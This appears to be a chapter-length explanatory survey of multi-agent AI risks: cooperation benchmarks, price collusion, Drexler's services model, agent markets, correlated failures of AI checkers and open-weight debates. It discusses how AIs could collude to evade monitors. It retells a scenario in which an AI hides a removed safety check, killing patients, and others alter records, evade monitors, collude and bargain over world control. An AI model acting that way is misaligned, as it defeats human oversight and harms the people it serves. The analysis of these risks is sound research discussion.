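*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but pursue it in incompatible ways. In the report's example, one copy of GPT-3.5 was trained on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. To make way for an emergency vehicle, one pulled to the right and the other to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve most such problems, except when agents have no time to communicate.

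Conflict is harder to resolve. It arises when agents' goals differ but overlap, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. The prisoner's dilemma and overfishing are examples. In GovSim, a 2024 test, groups of AI agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time.

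Another early test, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), measured generosity with a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, so generosity could benefit an agent only through its reputation. After each game, the better-scoring half of the 12 agents survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate in three of five runs, while GPT-4o became less generous in all five. Small differences at the start may have mattered, since the first generation of Claude agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of its resources in the three successful runs, but 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed.

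Newer models reason better, but this does not make them more cooperative. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. Each model was told to maximize its own points. When the models played only once, all the newer ones defected almost every time, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

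Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. All of them can support full cooperation in theory, but their results varied widely in practice. In the table, 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Repetition | Agents keep the same partners, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
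| Reputation | Agents get new partners each round and see their recent choices | 32% |
| Extended reputation | Agents also see how their partners' past partners behaved | 23% |
| Mediator | Agents may let a neutral program choose for them | 70% |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

Reputation did badly partly because the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated competition between models, with users switching to whichever scored best. Cooperation rose to 99 or 100 percent of the possible gain with repetition, mediators and contracts, but fell to 2 percent without any such arrangement.

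The success of contracts depended heavily on the experiment's software, which enforced every payment automatically. Companies can often rely on courts to enforce contracts, but rival governments cannot, and neither can anyone dealing with an AI strong enough to ignore a court. Repetition needs no enforcer, but it brought only 59 percent of the gain when the mix of models stayed fixed.

Models may also fail to help when helping has no downside for them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some more capable models cooperated less than weaker ones, even when explicitly instructed to cooperate. Tiny rewards for helping increased cooperation among models that understood the task but withheld help, and step-by-step procedures helped those that struggled to carry it out.

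AIs may eventually write the rules too. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, propose laws as short computer programs, and vote on them. The study used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When fish were plentiful, 75 percent of groups that could make laws survived without starvation, compared with 52.5 percent of groups that could not. This difference could be due to chance, because each condition had only 40 runs and the study made several comparisons.

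Lawmaking hardly helped when the lake shrank, and only 2.5 percent of the groups avoided starvation. Each agent needed seven fish a round, but the lake could eventually supply only 28, enough for four of the five agents. Agents often proposed expelling a member, but the others usually voted the law down. In a separate test, Rehm had models vote on different versions of one such law. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named a member who would be expelled immediately, and 55 percent when the expulsion would come later and the preview did not show who it would be. A starting reserve of 100 units worked better than expulsion for keeping everyone in the group. With the reserve, 27.5 percent of groups avoided starvation, nearly all of them with all five members still present.

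### Collusion and threats

The main objection to cooperative AI is that the abilities it develops are just as useful for harming others. If the two players in the table of payoffs are gas stations, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other station. The payoff of 3 each is then the profit of a cartel, and the table leaves out the drivers who pay for it. Repeating the game sustains this cartel for the same reason it sustains a safety agreement.

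Something like this may already have happened in Germany, where gas stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. Language models can do it too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to coordinate. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three simulated agents could message each other. In one case, an agent would try a higher price and the others would follow, and in another the agents agreed from the start to fix prices.

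Transparency makes unwanted cooperation between AIs more likely. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, agents that knew more about each other cooperated more, whether or not people wanted them to. This is also a problem for safety plans in which AIs check one another, since two AIs may both fail to report a problem if each can predict that the other won't report it.

Commitment can also support threats. Suppose company A publishes a program that it can no longer change. The program always defects if company B defects, and cooperates only 40 percent of the time if B cooperates. B does better by cooperating, because it then gets an average of 1.2 instead of 1, while A gets an average of 4.2. Although the programs are as open as CliqueBot, the company that committed first gets almost all the gain.

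Dafoe and colleagues recognized this danger from the beginning, but argue that cooperative skill should still do more good than harm if it improves greatly and spreads widely. Cooperation benefits those who take part, and when most parties can take part, fewer remain outside to be harmed. Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when rivals both improve. They also point to history, in which larger cooperative groups have tended to replace smaller ones, from single cells to animals and from tribes to states.

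The historical argument is weak, because many states grew by conquest, and the conquered did not always benefit. The argument about coercion is better, but it requires both sides to improve about equally. If one company's AI is far better than everyone else's at making threats, the improvements do not cancel out. The reply is therefore strongest when power is already balanced. Cooperative AI can help keep a plural future stable but may not be able to create one.

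A more practical reply is to favor tools that are better for cooperation than for coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that contracts needing everyone's consent may be safer than commitments one party can make alone. Under such a rule, company A could not have committed to its threat without B's consent. The Cooperative AI Foundation is also funding a project at Uppsala University to measure how good AI systems are at coercion. But some of the skills involved, such as making credible commitments, are also essential for cooperation.

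Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling how much AIs can know about one another. A designer could let AIs that trade with each other inspect each other's programs, but withhold that information from AIs that check one another. This is harder if the same model does both jobs, since its copies already know a good deal about how the others think.

### Who is party to the bargain

If cooperative AI succeeds, a world of many AIs should have fewer accidents between systems with the same goals and fewer damaging conflicts between systems with different goals. Rivals could keep agreements without a ruler to enforce them. But these benefits would go to whoever the AIs represent, and the four abilities don't ensure that this includes people.

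In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs almost perfectly solve the horizontal problem of cooperating with each other, but neither is bargaining for the people who think it represents them. Better cooperation makes this worse, because a conflict between the AIs might have revealed that they weren't representing those people.

People can also lose when every AI is loyal. Two companies could make an agreement that would use up a town's water, and the town might have no say if it had no AI of its own. Vallinder and Hughes treat it as an open question how to build agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against human laws or interests.

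The remedies that Hammond and colleagues list include keeping people involved in important commitments and limiting what AIs can commit to. Both have drawbacks. A company that waits for a person to approve each agreement may lose business to a rival whose AI can sign in seconds. If all the companies kept human approval, none would be at a disadvantage, but each could gain by dropping it first. This would be another prisoner's dilemma, and the companies would need a way to check one another and a reason to care about the next round.

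## Many specialized AIs and markets of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, thinks that even with superhuman AI, no single system needs to plan, judge and carry out a task such as a business deal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world of "comprehensive AI services," in which many systems each do a limited task and no single agent is in charge.

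Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A superb translation system needs to know about chemistry, sports and history, but its only job is to turn text in one language into text in another, which it can do without gathering money or resisting shutdown. Drexler expects AI research to work in a similar way. Some systems would propose new algorithms, others would test them, and engineers would use the results to build better services. Progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself.

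Even with many specialized services, one company could own the best system for every task, giving it much the same lead as OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. Drexler's proposal mainly protects people from the AI itself, by making it hard for any one system to pursue its own plans. It does not provide a balance among companies or countries.

### Proposing, checking and carrying out

Suppose a city wants a bridge. Under Drexler's scheme for engineering design, one system discusses the city's wishes with officials, and another turns them into technical requirements. Several systems then propose designs, while others simulate the designs and score them for cost and safety. Officials choose among the best few. Drexler applies the same division of labor to ambitious tasks in general, in what he later called the open agency model. Some AIs propose plans, others criticize them, people choose, and separate AIs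 carry out the choice. A bad proposal does harm only if the critics miss the problem and people accept the plan.

Developers also have to be careful about what they reward. Suppose a plan would be worth $100 million to a city. An honest description has a 60 percent chance of persuading officials, and one that hides the risks has a 90 percent chance. An advisor rewarded for results can expect $60 million from honesty and $90 million from deception. Drexler would instead reward it for how well the plan would work *if* the city adopted it. Both descriptions then score $100 million, so the advisor gains nothing by deceiving. He admits that competition can undo this, because companies that sell advice earn more when the advice is appealing.

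Critics doubt that hard problems divide so neatly. They argue that a system will fail at tasks that need insight if no part of it understands the whole problem, and that a part that does understand it may be as dangerous as the single agent Drexler hoped to avoid. The leading developers have since built mostly general models, which companies adapt to particular jobs with instructions, tools and permissions. These adaptations restrict what a system is allowed to do much more than they reduce its abilities, so safety depends on the permissions being enforced.

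### General ability from many agents

People design Drexler's services to fit together, but researchers at Google DeepMind think something similar could arise without a designer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this "patchwork AGI", meaning a group of agents that together can do nearly everything people can, although no single agent can.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to write a financial report. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write code that analyzes the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. Few businesses will pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper specialist is good enough, which encourages this division of labor. Shared communication standards let agents find and hire one another.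 With enough specialists, the whole network might become generally intelligent.

A developer can test a model before releasing it, but a network of agents has no release date before which someone could test it. The network might gain general ability gradually, or suddenly after someone introduces a better program for dividing up work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for groups that solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working together while gathering resources. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a separation of powers for economies of AI agents, also describes a gap between verifying each agent and ensuring the whole system is safe.

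A market can therefore look balanced because each agent is weak, even though one cluster of agents has become much stronger than its rivals. The DeepMind researchers would limit how much power and computing any cluster or owner can accumulate, which is the step that turns a collection of specialists into a future with many balanced AIs.

### A market with walls

AI agents may trade too quickly for people to supervise each deal. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped drive American stock prices down sharply within minutes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, warns that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy.

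The group proposes a market partly closed off from the rest of the economy. Agents might pay one another in a special currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, and would reach outside data and services only through approved channels. A completely closed market would be useless, but every connection to the outside is also a way for problems to spread. No single company can maintain these limits alone, because its competitors may let their agents trade freely. The group expects that without coordination, an open market will develop without anyone having planned it.

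Every agent in the walled market, including any created by other agents, would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legally responsible owner, so people harmed by an agent would know whom to sue. If the market gave each person a starting budget, owners might also have to prove that they were distinct human beings, so that no one could use fake accounts to collect extra budgets.

Agents could build reputations from signed certificates of past work. Reputation achieved only about a third of the possible gain in the *CoopEval* experiments on cooperation, so it may not be enough. In the DeepMind proposal, agents also deposit a bond before taking on risky jobs. Suppose an agent could gain $1,000 by cheating, but only if it isn't caught. If overseers catch one cheat in five, the bond must exceed $4,000 to make cheating unprofitable, because on average the agent gains $1,000 four times for every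 bond it loses. No bond could cover a catastrophe, and the same problem limits Buterin's proposal to rely on liability.

Circuit breakers would handle sudden trouble. If trades surged or one group began monopolizing resources, software could raise fees or slow the agents involved, and in an emergency it could pause all nonessential activity. People would then investigate before trading resumed. An agent that knew the limits could stay just below them, so the researchers would keep the triggers secret and change them. Even then, circuit breakers are better suited to a crash than to a group that gains power slowly.

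Safety checks take time and money, which gives careless agents an advantage. Certificates might offset this if customers paid more for certified agents. Insurers could also charge riskier agents higher premiums.

The hardest problem is deciding who would run the market. Someone must maintain the list of identities, freeze bonds and trigger a pause. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful person, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture these controls and use them against others. They recommend several independent overseers but do not explain how to keep them honest. A supporter of d/acc would recognize the danger, because decentralization is supposed to avoid this kind of central control.

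### An agent for every person

Séb Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, is more interested in what such a market could do for individuals. His personal essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict by private agreement if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, the people affected can rarely find one another, agree on terms and enforce them at a reasonable cost, but Krier thinks personal AI agents could do all three.

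He imagines a delivery truck approaching a street where a child has asthma. A detour would cost the company $3. Twenty households each ask 10 cents to let the truck through, and the child's family asks $5. The total is $7, so the truck's agent takes the detour. On a similar street without the family, the total is $2, so the agent pays and the truck drives through. A ban would have kept the truck off both streets, and without any rule it could have used both for free. The residents' agents could also waive the charge for a woman in labor on her way to the hospital.

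Agents could also help weak groups bargain. Ten thousand residents near a factory could quickly agree on a single price for accepting more pollution, which would be impractical through meetings. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access.

Private information remains a problem. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could each enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn these into one offer at a common price. He says owners would then do best by answering honestly. But suppose nine owners would each accept $10,000 and a tenth needs $30,000. The lowest common price that all ten would accept is $30,000, or $300,000 in total. If the developer can pay only $200,000, the deal fails even though the owners' true minimums add up to $120,000. If the developer can pay $500,000, the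 tenth owner can gain by asking for more than $30,000.

Different rules would solve some of these problems and create others. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary bargaining system can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy when the buyer and seller each know only their own value for the item and either might value it more. Easier communication does not change this. Krier also proposes taxing owners on the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but might be hard on someone who truly loves their house.

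Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. A poor family might accept the diesel fumes for 50 cents because it needs the money. Krier agrees that much depends on who holds which rights at the start. If the truck has a right to use the street, the family must pay to keep it away. He leaves these rights to existing law and democratic politics. He would also give everyone equal votes on some community matters, and he suggests public vouchers for basic agents.

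Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user an equal budget of the agents' currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The result is fair, by a test from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. But early studies suggest that stronger AI assistants negotiate better deals, so equal budgets would not give people equal bargaining power.

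Some friction is useful. One reader of Krier's essay pointed out that AI has made it very easy to send customized job applications. When applying took effort, employers could treat an application as a sign of interest.

The idea has begun to attract practical work. In a program thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) imagines agents that negotiate for people and verify agreements. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment in which agents help people at an event to meet, arrange dinners and negotiate community decisions. Low-stakes settings like these are sensible places to start because mistakes do little harm, but they will reveal less about how agents handle someone determined to cheat.

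An agent's loyalty may depend on who supplies it. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents, emphasizes the difference between agents that work within one platform and those that work across several. A shopping site has a reason to make its agent favor its own products. Krier expects competition to eliminate disloyal agents, but customers can switch only if they notice they got a bad deal.

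Krier does not expect bargaining to stop someone from releasing a pathogen. He leaves that to the state, which must also enforce contracts and forbid agents from taking catastrophic risks.

### When the checkers fail together

Most of these plans use AIs to check other AIs. Critics examine proposals, judges decide who loses a bond, and monitors watch for dangerous clusters. *Distributional AGI Safety* says that its layers of defense would be robust enough if their failures were largely uncorrelated. Layers that tended to fail together would give much less protection.

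Suppose each of three checkers misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose half of each checker's misses have one shared cause, such as a gap in their training data. All three then miss the same 5 percent of faults. The remaining misses are still independent and add only about 0.01 percent, so the three checkers together miss about 50 times as many faults as they would if all their misses were independent.

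| Number of checkers | No shared misses | A tenth of misses shared | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

When similar checkers share half their misses, ten are hardly better than two. Adding an unrelated checker helps much more. Two similar checkers and an unrelated one that also misses 10 percent would together miss only about 0.5 percent. The unrelated check might be a physical inspection or a mathematical proof instead of another language model.

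Real models do share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company tended to be more alike, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, and that AI judges favored models that resembled them.

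These studies used test questions, and some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so the results do not show how often several AIs would miss the same sabotage. They do suggest that buying checkers from different companies is not enough. Agent markets could make the problem worse, because the agents may be copies of one model with the same blind spots. *Distributional AGI Safety* notes that agents may be copies, and counts this as an advantage because copies coordinate well.

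AIs might also collude to fail together, but Drexler argues that people can readily prevent this. Collusion is easiest when the AIs are few and similar, deal with each other repeatedly, see one another's choices, and can succeed even if some refuse to join. Designers can use many critics with different training and opposing goals, and let any one of them expose the collusion. They can also start each task with fresh copies of an AI that remember nothing of earlier tasks, and give each copy only the information it needs. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler restates the argument and asks how to make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence.

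Suppose a critic earns 1 point for exposing a bad plan and would get 100 points if every critic stayed silent. It estimates that each of the others has a 90 percent chance of staying silent. With ten critics, the chance that the other nine all stay silent is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. Silence is then worth about 39 points on average, so the critic stays silent. With 50 critics, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent. Silence is then worth only about 0.6 points, so the critic exposes the plan.

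This calculation assumes that the critics decide separately. Identical copies might correctly expect to make the same choice, in which case adding more of them would not help. A large panel would also block good plans. If each of 50 critics independently raised a false alarm about 1 percent of good plans, at least one critic would object to about 40 percent of them. Someone would have to judge the objections, possibly a person who understood the plan less well than any of the AIs. Even some people who find Drexler convincing expect two superintelligences in a simple debate to collude.

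His argument is strongest for systems that answer a question and then forget it. Agents in a market have lasting identities, public reputations and repeated dealings, which make both honest trade and collusion easier. The DeepMind researchers would look for warning signs such as circular payments or prices that move together. Those methods can catch a clumsy cartel, but a group of capable agents could learn to hide these signs.

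### A balance that leaves people out

Even if AIs keep one another in check, people may lose their influence. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines this happening without any single AI taking over. Companies automate their management because this lets them make decisions and deals faster, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another. People find the new economy hard to understand and harder to regulate, and it gradually uses up things that humans need but machines do not, such as drinkable water and breathable air.

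Suppose companies run by people grow 5 percent a year and automated ones grow 30 percent. If the companies run by people start with 90 percent of an industry, they will have only about 11 percent of it after 20 years. They will also have grown to more than two and a half times their original size, so the people in them may not feel that anything has gone wrong.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report describes a related worry that AI services may be much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits, than vague ones, such as giving users something of real value. They would then give more power to companies that chase clicks than to people who want to live enjoyable lives.

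*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and government. Nora Ammann, who also warned of domination and chaos, co-wrote it. Societies have served people partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the leverage they had from being able to refuse them. These losses can reinforce one another. For example, companies that need few workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and a government that gets most of its taxes from those companies has little reason to resist.

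Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Critch that such stories depend largely on AIs that do not really serve their owners. A loyal AI would warn its owner about the danger. It could also compete as hard as any other AI while preserving the owner's wealth and control for later use.

Drexler gives another reason to expect people to stay in charge. Strategic decisions, unlike those in missile defense and financial trading, usually don't have to be made in a fraction of a second. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also offer a leader several excellent options. The leader loses little by taking an hour to choose, and has good reason to keep the authority to do so.

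Krier expects ordinary people to gain power because their agents can form coalitions with almost no effort. All three replies are somewhat persuasive, but the protections they describe would help different people. Those in Drexler's reply would help senior leaders, and those in Christiano's would help people who own something. Most people would depend on the bargaining agents Krier describes, which are useful only if their owners have rights that others must respect.

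Those rights depend on the state, and Krier concedes that a ruler cannot make a fully binding promise because no higher authority can enforce it. He hopes public records and automated audits will make abuse riskier for rulers. These checks would work best against a government that still needed its citizens' votes, taxes or labor. People would therefore be wise to secure their rights while they still had that leverage.

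### Rival superhuman AIs

In the AI Futures Project's scenario of competing superhuman AIs, the balance breaks down faster. Two companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris, begin 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain, and competition pushes them to release their AIs early. NeuroMorph's AI speeds up a hospital's software by removing a safety check. It doesn't tell the engineers about the risk, and four patients die.

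Rivalry also does some good. NeuroMorph more than doubles the share of its computing power that it spends on safety, and Elaris uses the resulting research to build a fairly trustworthy AI, Elara-3. A leaked memo raises fears about OpenBrain's Agent-4 and finally persuades the two companies to merge. The American government then has Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other, using isolated copies to prevent collusion. Elara-3 concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts cannot be certain, but they judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned. The president orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

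By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, has its own AI study the copy, but that AI is misaligned too. It evades the company's monitors, talks privately with Agent-4, and agrees to join forces, so it no longer acts as a check on Agent-4. The situation meets most of Drexler's conditions for collusion, because only two AIs are involved, their goals are compatible, and no independent critic can expose the deal.

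The AIs later do balance one another. Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI acquire biological weapons and influence over several countries' armed forces, but estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, so they bargain with Elara-3. DeepCent's AI receives half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The three build a new AI to enforce the agreement, which holds. People keep a share because one of the three AIs represents them. The scenario assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027* and that the American government is somewhat more competent, so it is not the most pessimistic version of a world with several rivals.

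Agent-4 also needs help from governments. After its shutdown, it publishes its own weights and offers to work for any country that will run it. The United States responds by offering other countries 15 percent of its AI computing power and access to Elara-3. More than a dozen countries, including India and Brazil, refuse because accepting would leave them dependent on Washington. They choose Agent-4, which is secretly working against them, because it is the only AI that powerful that they can run on their own computers.

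## Spreading access: open weights, public AI and shared training

Many proposals for keeping power balanced would give countries like these a better choice than Agent-4. They would spread capable AI to more companies, governments and individuals before one owner gets too far ahead for the others to restrain.

### Why large organizations pull ahead

Buterin makes the general argument in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*. He fears big government, big business and mobs, but he also thinks powerful institutions produce much of the world's progress, and he wants them to stay strong without any one dominating the rest. Economies of scale make this difficult. A company twice as large as its rival can often do more than twice as much, so its lead tends to grow.

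Buterin argues that in the past, large organizations were clumsy and their knowledge leaked as employees changed jobs, poor countries copied rich ones, and engineers took competitors' products apart. Suppose a leading company grows 12 percent a year and its rival grows 10 percent, but copying also adds 2 percent of the difference in their sizes to the rival each year. The leader then settles at twice the rival's size. If copying adds only 1 percent of the difference, the leader settles at three times the rival's size, and without copying the ratio grows forever.

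Buterin thinks both of these brakes are weakening while faster technical progress makes a lead more valuable. Automation lets a small staff run a worldwide business. The internet spreads ideas very well but does not spread control with them, and companies sell products that customers can use but cannot inspect or change. A chatbot subscriber, for example, sees only its answers, whereas a factory owner could once take apart a purchased machine.

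His remedies would make technology spread faster. Governments can require common standards, as the European Union did with USB-C charging ports, or ban contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Programmers can use copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to share its code. Users can connect new tools to a platform without its owner's permission, such as an app that shows a social network's posts without the company's ranking. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this adversarial interoperability.

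Buterin also suggests a tax modeled on Europe's carbon border levy. The more proprietary a product is, the higher the tax would be, falling to zero if the maker shared the technology. This might lead a company with a small advantage to share its technology, but a company whose AI was far better than everyone else's could pay the tax and keep its technology secret.

All of these measures give more people powerful tools, and Buterin accepts that this makes it more likely that someone will cause a catastrophe. As in his case for d/acc, he thinks spreading power is safe only if defense improves too. The 2026 dispute over open-weight models was largely about whether defense will improve.

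### The open letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within days. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close enough to the best American models to alarm Silicon Valley. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

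Microsoft then organized a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organizations eventually signed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, joined within days, but Anthropic did not. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits.

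The signers argue that open weights let a hospital or a small company use advanced AI without training its own model or depending on one supplier. Competition among many developers then keeps prices down and spreads the gains. They admit that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

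Many of the letter's signers have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that these models run on, and cloud companies rent out those chips. The letter also calls for American leadership in AI, so the signers' support for balance among companies is clearer than their support for balance among countries.

Dario Amodei replied on July 27 in a statement published by Anthropic. He said he had never sought a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He is concerned about the strongest ones because their developers cannot easily monitor how people use them, safeguards are hard to maintain, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn." He added that banning American businesses from using them would not address this, because legitimate businesses are not the likely attackers.

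Both sides therefore agree that release is permanent, but they disagree about who gains more from it. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defense could take years to deploy. He wants governments to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, and hopes even China would take part.

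Testing is a sensible way to settle part of the argument, but in practice it would restrict open-weight models more than closed ones. A developer whose closed model did poorly on a test could still release it with monitoring and strict limits on who may use it, which an open-weight developer could not do. A government could also reverse a mistaken delay a month later, but it could not undo a release of open weights. The signers could answer that a monopoly may also be hard to undo, and that a rule keeping only the most powerful models closed would leave the biggest advantage with a few companies.

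Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI, perhaps in secret, and he would keep powerful chips out of China to prevent this. Like Alexander's Plan C, this strategy relies on the leader using its advantage well. He also wants to stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. He says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones. If he is right, open models stay close to closed ones partly because leading companies sell access to their best models, and a company that kept its strongest model private would be harder to keep up with.

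### How far open models trail

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on what people measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

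*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists several other estimates. In May 2026 the group found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since the start of the year, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a larger gap, eight months, for DeepSeek V4 alone.

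Open models are further behind at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on short tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. Barry later used an index of such tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measured by | Date (2026) | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
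| CAISI | April | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

These figures do not show a steady trend, because the tests and models differ. AISI found that the hacking gap, which was between 6 and 10 months in 2025, had shrunk. But on Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, about as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at release. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap may be larger.

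A gap of a few months can still matter a lot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing, which the most capable closed models achieved on an average of 20 flaws and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

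Someone who wants a balance of power would want the gap between the best closed models and open-weight models to be as short as possible. AISI gives a reason to want a longer gap, which is that defenders who can use the best closed models have more time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A hospital with no access to those models, or no staff to use them, benefits little from the delay. Giving defenders early access to the strongest models and releasing the weights later could reconcile the two aims, but someone would have to decide who counts as a defender.

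Experience so far supports both sides. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

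Equal access to weights also does not mean equal power. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up some 550 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, so few people could run it at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that smaller models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year, which is encouraging for Buterin's hope that everyone will have a loyal AI on their own device. But if two rivals use the same model, the one with 100 times as many chips can run 100 times as many copies.

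### Training on many people's machines

Open weights still come from whoever could afford to train them. In 2026 that was often a large company, which can stop publishing its weights at any time. Shared training would let many owners pool their computers to train a model.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes shared training over the internet from a large company linking its own data centers. The methods overlap, but only shared training puts the work beyond a single owner's control.

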